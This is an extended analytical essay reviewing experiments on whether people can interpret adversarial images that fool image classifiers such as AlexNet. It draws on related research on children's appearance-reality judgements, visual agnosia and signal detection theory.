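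The static experiment holds up better than the same post suggests. Agreement rose over the eight trials, from about 23% to about 35% on the post's fitted line. Zhou and Firestone took this as a sign that people improve with practice. The post points out that all eight images stayed on the screen, so participants could also rule out images they had already used. But elimination alone cannot lift agreement above chance, since a person who knew nothing and used each image once would still average one match in eight. Agreement was close to twice the chance level at the start, before anyone could rule anything out, so people must have seen something in the static that pointed to the label. Zhou and Firestone note that a close look reveals a small shape in each image, often near the centre.

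Agreement on a label does not prove the next step in the argument, that people and classifiers respond to some of the same features. People may choose "baseball" because of the red stitching while AlexNet responds to a finer texture in the same image. A direct test would be to remove the stitching and check whether the label changes, but Zhou and Firestone tested the images as they were.

The way the images were made gives this step some indirect support. They were selected only for AlexNet's confidence, without regard to how they looked to people. If AlexNet ignored everything that people associate with baseballs, the red stitching in the image it labelled "baseball" would be a strange coincidence. Some visible features may have been by-products of others that mattered to AlexNet, but this is unlikely to explain agreement on most of the images. The same reasoning applies to the corner patches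 that resemble the target object, because they were made only to change the network's answer.

The weakest step in the argument is the explanation of why people reject the labels when they can answer freely. None of the experiments let participants say that an image resembled a bagel but did not appear to be one. Even the group that saw the question "What is this?" had to choose a label. It is very plausible that people would make this distinction, given how easily they make it when talking about clouds and rubber ducks, but the experiments did not measure whether they do.

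The argument works best for fooling images, since no label on AlexNet's list is correct for an abstract pattern. It explains less about the perturbed photographs, where a correct label was available. Inception V3 could have answered "subway train" but answered "milk can". The participants, however, could not choose "subway train" because the researchers had removed it from their options. The experiment shows that people can find the milk can in the patch, but having to choose a label does not explain why a small patch affected Inception V3's answer more than the train did.

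### Whether anyone recognised anything

Zhou and Firestone concede that their participants probably did not recognise most of the images, in the sense of quickly and spontaneously matching them to stored knowledge. They doubt that people could easily have named the target objects without some idea of the options. By this account, hardly anyone took the golden blob for a bagel. They also allow that the task may depend more on thought than on sight. A participant could reason that the blob is round and golden, that bagels are too, and that "bagel" is the most likely answer, without ever seeing the blob as bagel-like.

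They give three reasons why this doesn't undermine their results. First, labels and context also help people to identify ordinary objects in blurred or ambiguous pictures, and classifiers choose from a supplied list too. Second, people who meet such images outside the laboratory may know roughly what to expect, as a driver knows that an altered speed-limit sign must show a number. Third, the distinction between rapid recognition and slower reasoning may not apply to convolutional networks, so nobody can be sure that these networks recognise anything either. Both the people and the classifier might be "playing along" with a request for the most suitable label.

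This last reply preserves the comparison between people and classifiers but raises a problem for the analogy with the cloud. A person who says a cloud looks like a dog can also tell when something looks to be a dog, which is why the remark about the cloud is only about resemblance. If a classifier always just picks the best-fitting label, even for a photograph of a real bagel, it doesn't make this distinction and would have none to report even if its designers gave it a way to do so.

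"If they could" can therefore mean two things. A classifier might have information that separates bagels from things that merely look like them but no output for reporting it, or it might lack that information. If it has the information, a suitable extra output should largely solve the problem. When Nguyen and colleagues gave AlexNet an extra label for fooling images, the network seems to have learned only what the software's pictures look like. That result doesn't rule out the first possibility, but it shows that adding a label isn't enough to confirm it.

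### Why forced choice can reveal more than free description

Lepori and Firestone (2020) argue in *Can you hear me now?* that free description can seriously understate what people perceive. For example, some patients with damage to the visual part of the brain cannot say how a line in front of them is oriented, but can answer correctly when asked whether it is horizontal or vertical. This is a reason to let participants choose from a list of labels, though one might object that the list gives them too much help and that a fair test would ask them to describe the images freely.

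Lepori and Firestone's own experiments concerned speech. Earlier researchers had removed the parts of the sound of spoken commands that a speech-recognition program did not use. The program could still identify the commands, but no listener managed to write them down, and the researchers concluded that people heard only noise. Lepori and Firestone made new clips in the same way and ran five experiments with 100 people each. In one, listeners heard a clip played forwards and backwards and had to decide which version contained English. Both versions were equally long and loud, so listeners could not use length or loudness to tell them apart. In other experiments, listeners supplied the last word of a familiar phrase, such as "It is no use crying over spilled", or answered a simple sum. People who could not easily transcribe the clips could still do all of these tasks.

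Their results are good evidence that people can perceive something they fail to describe. They give weaker support to the argument about images, because the clips really did contain speech. A listener who heard the mangled phrase and supplied "milk" had recognised some of the words, and the easier test revealed recognition that free description had missed. A forced choice about a fooling image can show that a person is sensitive to a faint resemblance, but not that the person recognises a bagel.

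### Predicting which images people can decipher

Zhou and Firestone do not expect people to decipher every adversarial image. They doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the famous altered panda, even when forced to choose, and suggest that human eyesight may simply be too coarse for such changes. They also propose a general rule, which they call the "knowable noise" conjecture. It says that an attack will tend to produce images that people judge to resemble the target if it meets three conditions:

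- the noise is visible to a physical sensor such as the eye;
- the image is robust and transferable, which means that it still fools the classifier after changes such as rotation or resizing and also fools other classifiers;
- the classifier under attack is about as accurate as people on a wide range of images.

The conjecture would be useful if true, because attacks on real machines mostly have to survive changes of angle and distance, and a person who saw such an image might be able to tell what it would make the machine do. The conjecture is also fairly cautious. It predicts that people will tend to see a resemblance to the target, not that they will mistake the image for it. The word "tend" allows for exceptions, like the three images whose labels people rejected in the first experiment, so the conjecture is hard to refute with single examples. A fair test would need a large set of images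 that meet all three conditions, chosen without regard to how they look to people.

Of the eight experiments, the one with 3D objects probably comes closest to such a test. The altered textures were visible and fooled Inception V3 from several viewpoints, and the network was accurate on ordinary photographs. People agreed with the network on 60% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance, and agreement was above chance for 78% of the objects. That fits the conjecture, but the effect was small, even though participants had only two labels to choose from and saw photographs of both kinds of object.

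Nartker, Zhou and Firestone (2023), in *When will AI misclassify?*, used ordinary photographs, with no added noise, that many different classifiers get wrong. A classifier might label a bird casting a shadow "sundial", or a straw beach umbrella "broom". In the first of five experiments, participants accurately predicted which photographs machines would misclassify. In the next three, they predicted what the wrong label would be, so they were doing more than picking out unusual pictures. In the last, participants saw the photographs one at a time in a continuous stream and could still anticipate the errors.

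These results extend the earlier findings to images that nobody designed to fool a machine. The labels also make sense as reports of resemblance, since a straw umbrella has bristles and a handle like a broom's. But people can predict an error without being inclined to make it, as teachers often do with a pupil's spelling. Someone who predicts "sundial" has noticed what the shadow resembles and can also see that the main object in the photograph is a bird. The classifier's list of labels included many kinds of bird, so the need to choose a label cannot by itself explain why the shadow influenced its choice more than the bird did.

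## The view that classifiers respond to different features

Dujmović and colleagues, three psychologists at the University of Bristol, accept that many fooling images share something visible with the things a classifier calls them, but doubt that this explains the classifier's answers. One image contains a fluorescent orange curve, and AlexNet labels it "volcano". A person can use the curve to narrow the answer to orange, curved things, but a lighter or a table lamp fits about as well as a volcano. AlexNet chose "volcano" from 1,000 labels with more than 99% confidence, so it was probably responding to something that people don't use.

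The Bristol group's argument extends beyond one set of experiments. Many neuroscientists regard convolutional networks as the best available models of how the primate brain identifies objects, and the group thinks that fooling images count against this view. Firestone wrote a signed review of a draft of their paper, and the journal *eLife* published his comments with the group's replies. The published paper has five experiments, one more than the draft, and no longer includes several of the passages he criticized.

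### How often people chose the machine's label

In the 48-label task, people agreed with AlexNet on average about 10% of the time (chance was 2.08%), or on fewer than five images each. None of the 335 people in the two groups agreed with it on as many as half of the trials. For at least three-quarters of the images in each group, people's most common choice was not AlexNet's label. When Dujmović and colleagues ranked the labels for each image by how many people had chosen them, AlexNet's label came ninth on average in one group and tenth in the other.

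This can be consistent with Zhou and Firestone's finding that AlexNet's label was among people's top five choices for 63% of the images, if the label ranked very low on the rest. If its average rank was three on those 30 images, it would need to average about 19 on the other 18 to bring the overall average to nine. A label drawn at random from those outside the top five would have an average rank of 27, so for over a third of the images people apparently saw little connection between AlexNet's label and the image.

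The Bristol group found the same unevenness across individual images. A few, such as the chain-link fence, depict the thing named. Others have features that fit the label but fit several other labels as well, like the repeated rectangles in the image labelled "computer keyboard". Agreement was at or below chance on 21 of the 48 images.

In his review, Firestone objects that the remaining 27 images are a majority, and that calling them "a subset" makes them sound like a handful. He also thinks the critics focused on the wrong task. Zhou and Firestone had called choosing among 48 labels "taxing and unnatural", and agreement was reliably above chance for over 85% of the images when there were only two labels. Dujmović and colleagues replied that they chose the 48-label task because it is closest to what a classifier does and because its result was the most impressive. That is a good reason if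 the question is whether people and classifiers label images alike, but it matters less if the question is only whether people can see anything in the images.

### What blindfolded participants would score

The 45% baseline for blindfolded participants comes from the binomial formula. Dujmović and colleagues used it to find the probability that a guesser gets $k$ matches in the 48-label task:

$$P(k) = \binom{48}{k}\left(\frac{1}{48}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{47}{48}\right)^{48-k}$$

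The first term counts the ways of picking which $k$ trials are the matches. The other two give the probability of a match on each of those trials and a miss on all the others. The formula gives 36.4% for $k = 0$ and 37.2% for $k = 1$, which leaves 26.4% of guessers with two or more matches. Zhou and Firestone's method adds half of the 37.2%, which gives 26.4 + 18.6, or about 45%.

The baseline is below 50% because guessers' scores are lopsided. A guesser can't score below zero but occasionally scores four or five, so more guessers fall below the average of one match than above it.

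Firestone pointed out that this helps his side, because a reader would probably assume a baseline of 50%, and the reported 88% is even further above 45%. He is right, and the calculation does not weaken the claim that people beat chance.

A stricter approach is to count only people whose scores are too high to be plausible luck. The blog post *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* did this independently with the public data:

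| Task | People above chance, as first reported | People reliably above chance, in the blog post |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's label or random foil | 98% | 81% |
| Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 31% |
| Guess the machine's label from 48 | 88% | 47% |
| Match static to a label | 81% | 8% |
| Altered digits | 89% | 15% |
| 3D objects | 83% | 16% |

The two columns have very different baselines. In the 48-label task, a person needed four matches to pass the stricter test, which fewer than 2% of guessers would manage. So 47% is far above chance, though much lower than 88%. The draft by Dujmović and colleagues contained a similar test of the same data and described the result as a drop from 88% to about 58%. Firestone objected that nothing had dropped, because the baseline had changed as well. Dujmović and colleagues deleted the passage, its accompanying table and the phrase "statistically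 unsound". In the published version, they call the original measure reasonable for testing whether agreement exceeds chance, but misleading about how much people agree.

The 8% for static is low mostly because there were so few trials. Each person saw only eight labels, and the post's code sets a stricter threshold for this task than its text describes (a 99% confidence interval instead of 95%). By my arithmetic, a person had to get five of the eight right to pass, when the average was 2.3. Fewer than 1% of people guessing at random would have passed, so even 8% is some evidence that people saw something.

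The post also seems to include data from participants who clicked through very fast, whom Zhou and Firestone had excluded. This would lower most of its figures a little.

### Foils that look similar

In the short conference paper *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2019) tested people with wrong labels that shared visible features with the image. They took ten of the 48 patterned images and gave each four labels, AlexNet's and three others from the ImageNet list that they thought fit. For the orange curve, the options were "lighter", "missile", "table lamp" and "volcano". One hundred people chose AlexNet's label on 28.5% of trials, where chance was 25%.

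The conference paper had no proper comparison for this figure because its other experiment offered ten labels instead of four. The journal paper adds one, in which another 100 people saw the same ten images with AlexNet's label and three random foils. They agreed with AlexNet on 49.8% of trials, where chance was again 25%. If people either saw the connection or guessed at random, they saw it on about 33% of trials with random foils and about 5% with similar-looking ones.

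The Bristol group designed this experiment to put people under the same conditions as AlexNet, as Firestone recommends. AlexNet's list of labels also included "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", but it assigned "volcano" more than 99% confidence. People given the same alternatives showed almost no preference for "volcano".

Firestone raises three objections in his review. First, Zhou and Firestone had already shown that a closer foil lowers agreement, using AlexNet's second choice as the foil. Second, agreement in the new experiment was still slightly but reliably above chance. Third, he calls the selection of labels a form of double-dipping, because the experimenters share human vision with their participants, so the labels that looked best to them were bound to look good to the participants too.

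The last objection is serious, and Dujmović and colleagues acknowledged the danger. They had tried to limit it by leaving out foils closely related to the machine's label, such as "acoustic guitar" for an image labelled "electric guitar". Firestone suspected that leaving out "basketball" for the "baseball" image was self-serving, but a related foil would probably have lowered agreement further, so the omission worked against Dujmović and colleagues. The ten images were not unusually hard either. In the original 48-label task, people had agreed with AlexNet on 7.9% of trials for these ten images, a rate not significantly different from the 10% for all 48.

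Because the labels were hand-picked, the 28.5% doesn't measure how people would do with a fair sample of labels. Hand-picking is less of a problem for the comparison with AlexNet, because the experimenters needed only to find rival labels that people find as good as AlexNet's label but that AlexNet ranks lower. They could not have found any if people and AlexNet ranked labels in the same way.

The two sides also dispute who first suggested that people were making educated guesses. Firestone says that he and Zhou always believed people were guessing from surface features such as colour. Dujmović and colleagues reply that he is quoting the worry that led to the experiment with AlexNet's second choice, and that he and Zhou concluded the opposite. They are right about the text, since Zhou and Firestone wrote after that experiment that people "can appreciate deeper features" in the images. The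 experiment doesn't establish this, because AlexNet had given its first choice more than 99% of its confidence, so its second choice need not have been the most tempting alternative for a person.

### Two images with the same label

Agreement might be uneven because AlexNet has learned some categories much as people have and others quite differently. If so, any fooling image for a category it has learned much as people have should make sense to people. Dujmović and colleagues could test this because the evolutionary program had produced five images for each label. For ten labels, they asked 100 people which of the five images looked most like the labelled thing and which looked least like it. Another 200 people then labelled either the ten best images or the ten worst, choosing for each image from AlexNet's label and three random alternatives. AlexNet was equally confident about both sets.

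Agreement was far above the chance level of 25% for the best images and reliably below it for the worst. People therefore tended to prefer a random label for the worst images. In the draft's version of the experiment, one image labelled "tile roof" had about 17% agreement, although another with the same label had reached 75% in the foil experiment.

Firestone replied in his review that he and Zhou had predicted this. They had found a few such images themselves, and had suggested that these attacks may always produce a mixture of good and bad images. Someone who looks for the bad ones will find them. The experimenters had also chosen the best and worst images themselves in the draft, as in the conference paper. After the reviewers complained, they repeated the experiment with images chosen by the separate group of 100, and the result held.

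The new version removes the suspicion that the experimenters' taste produced the effect, but it still compares extremes, so it doesn't show how a typical fooling image would fare. Firestone considers the original 48 images a fairer sample, because he and Zhou used the ones that Nguyen and colleagues had printed. Using printed images is fairer than picking them by eye, though researchers may well print their more striking ones. The experiment does count strongly against the idea that AlexNet shares people's notion of a tile roof, since one image that AlexNet classified as a tile roof looked to people less like a tile roof than like other things.

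### Digits and newly made static

The journal paper next compares four kinds of fooling image from the original collection: patterns and static, each made to fool either a photograph classifier or a digit classifier. After exclusions, 198 people labelled ten images of each kind, choosing from ten labels. Agreement averaged 26% for the photograph classifier's images (chance was 10%). For the digit classifier's images, it was 13.5% for patterns, which was reliably above chance, and 10.4% for static, which was not.

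Firestone counted the 13.5% as another success because his critics had thought these images looked completely uninterpretable. Dujmović and colleagues replied that people had favoured the digits 0 and 1 whatever the image. Without the four images most affected by this habit, agreement on the digit images was 10.2%. This bias resembles the overuse of "8" in Zhou and Firestone's own digit experiment and makes a small excess over chance hard to interpret.

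They also argued about an image that AlexNet labels "lesser panda", a label people were reluctant to choose. Firestone suggested that participants didn't know the term and would have chosen "red panda", because the image has a red patch in the middle. Dujmović and colleagues replied that choosing a label because of a red patch was the kind of guessing they had in mind.

The clearest result comes from static that the Bristol group generated. They started with random pixels and repeatedly adjusted them to raise a network's score for a chosen label, until the network gave that label more than 99% confidence. They made half of the images for AlexNet and half for a later network, ResNet-18. On each trial, the 200 participants saw three of these images beside five photographs of, say, a robin, and were asked to pick which of the three contained one. Agreement with the networks' labels was at chance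 (33.3%) for both networks, and no image did reliably better.

People had done much better with the older static images in Zhou and Firestone's experiment, but those images contained small shapes, so "static" covers at least two kinds of picture. Firestone called the new experiment the most interesting part of the paper and accepted that it shows chance-level performance, though he would attribute this to the limits of human eyesight. He objected to the draft abstract's claim that such images are "easy" to generate, because the other experiments had mostly failed to eliminate agreement. The published abstract refers to "well-known methods" instead, although the text still calls generating the images straightforward.

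This experiment also bears on the phrase "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", which Firestone says any reliable agreement refutes. Dujmović and colleagues point out that the original claim is only that "it is possible to produce" such images. A few undecipherable images are enough to make that true, however well people do on the others. Zhou and Firestone's results refute the claim that fooling images in general mean nothing to people, but the new static supports the narrower claim that some of them mean nothing.

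### Images that fool ten networks

The journal's reviewers asked whether classifiers agree with one another about adversarial images. If a second network can't recognize an image made for the first, it is hardly surprising that people can't either. In response, Dujmović and colleagues added a final experiment. From 10,000 images generated by the same evolutionary program, they selected 20 that at least nine of ten networks confidently labeled the same way. The ten included AlexNet and newer designs such as DenseNet-161.

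Two groups of 100 people then chose among four labels for each image. One group saw the networks' label with three random ones from the set, and chose the networks' label well above the chance rate of 25%. The other group saw it with labels for similar-looking objects, and chose it slightly but reliably less than 25% of the time. The researchers found these foils by asking 20 other people to suggest three labels for each image, then looking for similar entries in the ImageNet list. This method makes the choice of foils depend less on the experimenters' own judgment, but it also biases the options toward answers that people had already given.

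Any two of the networks gave the same label more than 90% of the time. But people agreed with the networks about as rarely as they had on the ten images in the first foil experiment, which the researchers had not chosen for fooling many networks. People agreed with one another more than with the networks, so they weren't answering at random.

These results come closest to directly testing the "knowable noise" conjecture, which predicts that people tend to judge such images to resemble their targets. The 20 images are plainly visible and fool many networks, as the conjecture requires. They meet its other conditions less clearly, because the experiment didn't check whether rotation or resizing disrupts the effect, and AlexNet is considerably less accurate than a careful person.

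The group with random foils supports the conjecture if "resemble" means only that an image looks more like its target than like some unrelated thing, but the group with similar foils counts against it if the word means that people would pick the target out from things that look alike. Zhou and Firestone's wording allows the weaker reading, but their hope that people could help foresee a machine's mistakes requires something closer to the stronger one. A guard who can see only that a sticker is vaguely orange and curved can't tell whether the machine will label it a lighter or a volcano.

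The selection of images also biased the test against the conjecture. Before choosing the 20, Dujmović removed any that looked like examples of the labelled thing. That makes sense for a study of images that are supposed to be adversarial, but the conjecture concerns what an attack tends to produce, and the removed images would have been the strongest evidence for it. The paper doesn't report how many were removed.

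### Where the two sides conflict

Much of the dispute arises because the two sides measure different things. People choose AlexNet's labels more often than chance would predict, but they also disagree with AlexNet on most images when the list of labels is long. These findings are compatible, and Firestone's review proposes a compromise in nearly those terms. Zhou and Firestone also acknowledged that people would fail entirely on some adversarial images, so the new static images do not contradict their paper.

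Some of the stronger statements in "Humans can decipher adversarial images" conflict with the new evidence. The paper described the agreement in its first experiment as "surprisingly universal" and human intuition as possibly "a surprisingly reliable guide" to machine errors. But agreement fell from about 50% to 28.5% (chance is 25%) when the foils changed, so the agreement is not universal and intuition is not a reliable guide. The claim about deeper features also looks doubtful, because colour, curvature and repetition seem to be enough for people to do the task.

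A cloud that looks like a dog shares only its outline, though, so the comparison doesn't need deeper features. The critics describe an educated guess from superficial features, which is close to what it means for one thing to look like another. The forced-choice explanation accounts for why AlexNet, which must pick a label, gave an answer to an abstract pattern, but not for why it settled on that particular answer. If it were choosing the best resemblance by features that people also use, it should have scored "volcano", "lighter" and "table lamp" about equally, since people were torn between them.

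Dujmović and colleagues conclude that people and current networks categorise objects "in fundamentally different ways", which goes further than their results require. AlexNet's 99% confidence is weak evidence of a difference, since the softmax can turn a modest lead into near certainty. The agreement among ten networks is better evidence, because it concerns the labels they chose rather than their confidence. But all ten had learned from the same ImageNet photographs, and networks trained on images closer to what people see might choose differently, as the researchers acknowledge in their discussion. Networks might also respond to the same orange curve as people do, along with some finer detail that decides the label. Choices among labels can't distinguish that possibility from a wholly different way of seeing.

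## Experiments that can tell resemblance from recognition

A viewer who notices only colour can do well in a forced choice. Suppose the viewer has to choose between the machine's label and a random foil, and colour rules out the foil on half of the trials. The viewer gets all of those right and half of the rest by guessing, for a score of 75%. The figure of half is invented, but the result is close to that of Zhou and Firestone's first experiment, in which people agreed with the machine on 74% of trials. With 48 labels, a viewer who used colour to narrow the list to ten equally good candidates, always including the machine's, would agree with the machine 10% of the time, which is about what people scored and about five times what guessing would give.

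These sums show that a viewer could get such scores from colour alone, without seeing anything bagel-like in the picture, but not that people did so. Testing more people only makes it more certain that the score is above chance. Closer foils can make colour useless but leave other cues, such as curvature. A correct choice shows that the viewer had some information favouring one label over the others. The same is true for a photograph of a real bagel, so a forced choice can't show that people recognise the bagel but only see a resemblance in the blob.

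### Other ways of asking

In free naming, people say what they see without choosing from a list. Someone who calls a golden blob a "bagel" must have got the idea from the image and from memory, which is much better evidence of a match with stored knowledge than picking "bagel" over "pinwheel". But people also say "a dog" when they look at a cloud, so the name alone doesn't show whether they think they are looking at a real dog. A failure to name is also hard to interpret, since listeners in Lepori and Firestone's speech experiments partly understood clips that they could not easily write down.

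If a list of labels includes "none of these", someone who would have picked "baseball" only because "roof" was worse can reject both. But people may choose "none of these" either because the image resembles nothing on the list or because it resembles a baseball but doesn't appear to be one. The number who choose it also depends on how close a match people think the experimenter wants, so changing the instructions could change the result even if everyone saw the same thing.

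Asking separate questions avoids the first of these problems. A person can answer "a dog" to "What does it look like?" and "a cloud" to "What is it?". But "look like" is ambiguous, and people can answer "What is it?" from background knowledge. Participants who know that a computer made all the images can deny that any of them is a bagel without looking closely. It would be better to ask "Does anything here resemble a bagel?" and "Does this appear to show an actual bagel?", and to include ordinary photographs so that the answer to the second question is sometimes yes.

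Confidence ratings are useful only if it is clear what participants are confident about. A person can be certain that a cloud looks like a dog without believing it is one. If participants in a forced choice rate their confidence in "bagel", a high rating may mean only that they are sure "bagel" fits better than "pinwheel". Asking how sure they are that the picture shows an actual bagel is more informative, though some people give high ratings more readily than others on any scale.

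Short viewing times limit slow reasoning such as "it is round and golden, so probably a bagel". If people can name an object after a glimpse, they have probably matched it to memory quickly. But a glimpse also hides details that would reveal a fake. Zhou and Firestone mention earlier work in which people classified a distorted picture of a dog as a cat when they saw it for 63 milliseconds and had limited response options. Those pictures were designed using models of the human retina and of the blurring in primate vision, so the result may not extend to images made only to fool a machine. Comparing short and long exposures would help. If people take an image for a cat at 63 milliseconds but reject it after five seconds, it resembles a cat closely enough to deceive a hurried viewer.

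### Children and the sponge that looks like a rock

Psychologists have the most experience with asking separate questions about appearance and reality, because they have asked young children such questions for decades. In *Development of the appearance–reality distinction*, Flavell, Flavell and Green (1983) showed preschool children a sponge that looked like a rock. After the children had handled it and discovered that it was a sponge, the experimenter asked them what it looked like and what it really and truly was.

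According to Moll and Tomasello, most children between four and five answered both questions correctly, while the vast majority of three-year-olds said that the object was a sponge and also looked like one. Researchers call this mistake a *realism error*, and the opposite mistake, saying "rock" both times, a *phenomenism error*. *Development of Knowledge About the Appearance-Reality Distinction* (Flavell, Green and Flavell, 1986) reports seven further studies in which many three-year-olds failed even the simplest versions of the task, and attempts to teach them the distinction did not help.

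Older children still say that the sponge looks like a rock after they learn what it is. Moll and Tomasello point out that this would be unexplained if knowing what a sponge is really did make it look spongier, as one could argue in defense of the three-year-olds.

*Understanding violations of Gricean maxims in preschoolers and adults* describes a more damaging objection from the psychologist Michael Siegal, who suggested that young children may not notice the difference between two similar questions that need different answers. The child has already called the object a rock and then agreed that it is a sponge, so it is odd for an adult to ask about both again.

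*Children's Perseverative Appearance–Reality Errors Are Related to Emerging Language Skills* (Deák, Ray and Brenneman, 2003) tested this objection with pairs of questions that had nothing to do with disguises. In the first experiment, 12 children of each age saw photographs such as one of a monkey holding cookies. The experimenter asked whether it looked like a monkey or like cookies, and then whether it had a monkey or had cookies. In the second experiment, 32 children of each age saw objects such as a wooden house shape with a bow attached. The table gives the share of objects for which children answered both questions correctly. Each question had two options, so guessing would give 25%.

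| Task | Age 3 | Age 4 | Age 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: disguised objects | 32% | 28% | 68% |
| First experiment: "looks like" and "has" | 28% | 43% | 62% |
| Second experiment: disguised objects | 27% | 57% | not tested |
| Second experiment: "looks like" and "has" | 53% | 78% | not tested |
| Second experiment: "is made of" and "has" | 42% | 78% | not tested |

Many children gave the same answer twice even when nothing was disguised. In the first experiment, children who did badly on the photographs also tended to do badly on the disguised objects (a correlation of 0.58 after allowing for age). In a later review, Deák describes an even easier version, in which an experimenter shows a child a picture of a dog and a bird and asks which one flies in the sky and which one chews on bones. Some children gave the same answer to both questions, though presumably none of them thought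 that birds chew bones. These children also made many errors about appearance and reality.

So a three-year-old who says "sponge" twice may understand that the thing looks like a rock. Still, the question format probably isn't the whole problem. In the second experiment, three-year-olds asked "looks like" and "has" questions got both answers right for about half of the undisguised objects, but only about a quarter of the disguised ones. The wording of the questions may matter less than their sequence. Children did no better when Deák and colleagues asked the clearer questions "Do you really use it as a …?" and "Is its shape and color like a …?" *All Great Ape Species and Two-and-a-Half-Year-Old Children Discriminate Appearance From Reality* (Karg, Schmelz and colleagues, 2014) mentions that Flavell's group also found the same levels of success and the same errors among Mandarin-speaking children,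 so a quirk of English can't be responsible.

Other researchers have tried to remove language from the task. In a 1971 study that Karg and colleagues cite, children aged four to six saw two sticks whose lengths a visual illusion seemed to reverse. When they could respond without words, 58% succeeded, but only 30% answered both spoken questions correctly. Karg and colleagues tested 24 children aged about two and a half, who wanted the longer of two sticks for a hungry duck puppet. The sticks were partly covered so that the long one appeared shorter. The children reliably chose the long stick if they had seen the sticks uncovered, but not otherwise. However, a child could succeed just by remembering which side the long stick was on, without thinking about how the sticks now looked. The task also concerns size, which a viewer can judge without knowing what kind of thing a stick is.

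Moll and Tomasello kept the question about kinds but changed the task. In their first study, 24 three-year-olds saw six pairs of objects, such as a chocolate bar and an eraser that looked like one. The experimenter asked for "the real, true chocolate" and for the thing that "only looks like chocolate". The children chose correctly 69% and 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In the second study, another 24 children saw the fake chocolate by itself and had to point to a real chocolate bar or an ordinary eraser to show what it looked like and what it really was. They were right about its appearance 64% of the time and about its identity only 34% of the time.

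In the second study, children pointed to the chocolate bar about as often when asked what the object looked like (about 64% of the time) as when asked what it was (about 66%). Moll and Tomasello conclude that three-year-olds can tell a real thing from a fake when the two are side by side, but can't yet keep in mind two ways of seeing a single object. Deák's explanation, that children repeat an answer across successive questions, would fit the second study about as well. It fits the first less well, because a child who always pointed to the same object would have averaged 50% correct.

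The three-year-olds also made a different type of error. In Flavell's task, they mostly named what the object really was, but in this one they mostly chose what it looked like. Moll and Tomasello think that hearing the words "rock" and "sponge" reminds children what the thing is, whereas seeing the objects draws their attention to the visual match. If changing the format can reverse the typical error, an error in one format is poor evidence about what the child sees.

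By about age five, children usually report an appearance and a different identity for the same object, so the ability that Zhou and Firestone attribute to adults develops early. The classic task provides less evidence about weak resemblances, because it uses objects like a sponge that convincingly appears to be a rock, whereas a fooling image resembles a bagel without appearing to be one.

### Patients who can copy what they cannot identify

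Brain damage can leave people able to see a shape but unable to tell what it is. *Visual agnosia* is a failure to recognise things by sight that poor eyesight, language problems or general mental decline cannot explain. Neurologists traditionally divide it into apperceptive and associative types. In *apperceptive* agnosia, the damage affects perception itself. *Assessing higher-order visual functions* defines *associative* agnosia as a condition in which high-level perception is intact but fails to call up the knowledge that would identify the object. A patient with associative agnosia may copy a drawing accurately, or match it to an identical one, without knowing what it shows.

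*Visual Agnosia for Line Drawings and Silhouettes* (Hiraoka, Suzuki and colleagues, 2009) describes a woman who had a stroke in the region supplied by the right posterior cerebral artery, towards the back of the brain. She could precisely copy line drawings of objects but could not name the objects from the drawings, although she still recognised the real objects and photographs of them.

Her success with real objects helps to locate her difficulty. A patient who can't name a drawing of a key may have lost the word or may no longer know what keys are, but neither explanation works for someone who recognises a real key. Her difficulty must have arisen somewhere between seeing the lines and reaching knowledge that she still had. The case is also hard to explain with a simple version of the recognition theory of pictures, since she could still recognise objects but line drawings no longer triggered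 that ability.

The same fact supports an objection, though. A photograph contains colour, texture and shading, which an outline drawing lacks. Perhaps her perception of shape was slightly impaired, and she recognised objects only when these features made up for it. On this view, she could see each line well enough to copy it but could not see the lines together as a key.

An accurate copy doesn't show that a patient's perception is normal. *Making Memories* describes a child with visual agnosia, known as L., who copied a complicated geometric figure well but very slowly, starting with a triangle at the top left and adding one segment at a time. After 15 minutes, L. could remember some details but could not put them together into a whole. Anyone can copy a page of an unfamiliar script in this way without seeing the letters as a reader does. Researchers would also have to check how quickly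 and in what order a patient copies, and whether the patient can tell apart shapes that differ only in overall arrangement.

The two kinds of agnosia are also less distinct than their traditional names suggest. *Differentiation of Types of Visual Agnosia Using EEG* notes growing recognition that the impairment can arise at any of many stages of visual processing. Charnallet, Carbonnel and colleagues (2008), in *Associative Visual Agnosia*, report a very severe case that standard theories can explain only by assuming damage to both the stored descriptions of what objects look like and the visual knowledge attached to them. They prefer an account in which people identify objects from memories of particular past encounters.

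Agnosia is therefore good evidence that someone can see a shape well enough to copy it without recognizing the object. It provides less evidence about whether someone can see that a drawing resembles a kind of object without recognizing it. Two drawings of a key can be matched by comparing them, but seeing that a drawing looks like a key requires knowing what keys look like. A patient who can't use that knowledge may also be unable to report the resemblance. A useful test would be to ask such patients to choose between "key" and "teapot" for a drawing they cannot name. Doing well would show that they were still somewhat sensitive to the resemblance, even though they couldn't identify the drawing.

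### Two questions about three images

An example with invented numbers shows how separate questions work for fooling images. Suppose 100 people see a photograph of a bagel, a fooling image labelled "bagel" and plain noise, and answer two yes-or-no questions about each. The last row gives the number who would choose "bagel" over "pinwheel" if everyone who saw a resemblance chose "bagel" and everyone else guessed.

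| Number of people out of 100 (invented) | Bagel photograph | Fooling image | Plain noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Does anything here resemble a bagel?" Yes | 98 | 70 | 6 |
| "Does this appear to show an actual bagel?" Yes | 95 | 5 | 2 |
| Forced choice: "bagel" | 99 | 85 | 53 |

In the forced choice, people respond to the fooling image much more as they do to the bagel than as they do to noise. When asked whether it is an actual bagel, they respond almost as they do to noise, and someone who asked only that question might conclude that the image means nothing to people. Together, the answers show that most people see a resemblance to a bagel but few mistake the image for one.

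If 97 people instead saw a resemblance and 90 thought the picture showed a real bagel, the image would be a good fake, like a photograph of a wax bagel. If only eight saw a resemblance and three thought the bagel was real, the image would be no more meaningful to people than noise, which seems to be the case for the newly made static of Dujmović and colleagues.

### Ability and readiness to say "real"

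The number of yes answers depends both on how well people can tell real bagels from lookalikes and on how willing they are to say "real". A person who calls everything real will be right about every real bagel. Signal detection theory, a standard method in the study of perception, separates these two factors.

The theory assumes that each image gives the viewer some amount of evidence that it shows a real bagel. The amount varies from one occasion to the next, and its values form a bell curve for real bagels and another for lookalikes, with the same spread. The viewer says "real" whenever the evidence passes a cut-off. A *hit* is saying "real" to a real bagel, and a *false alarm* is saying it to a lookalike. If $H$ and $F$ are the proportions of hits and false alarms, then

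$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\text{and}\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

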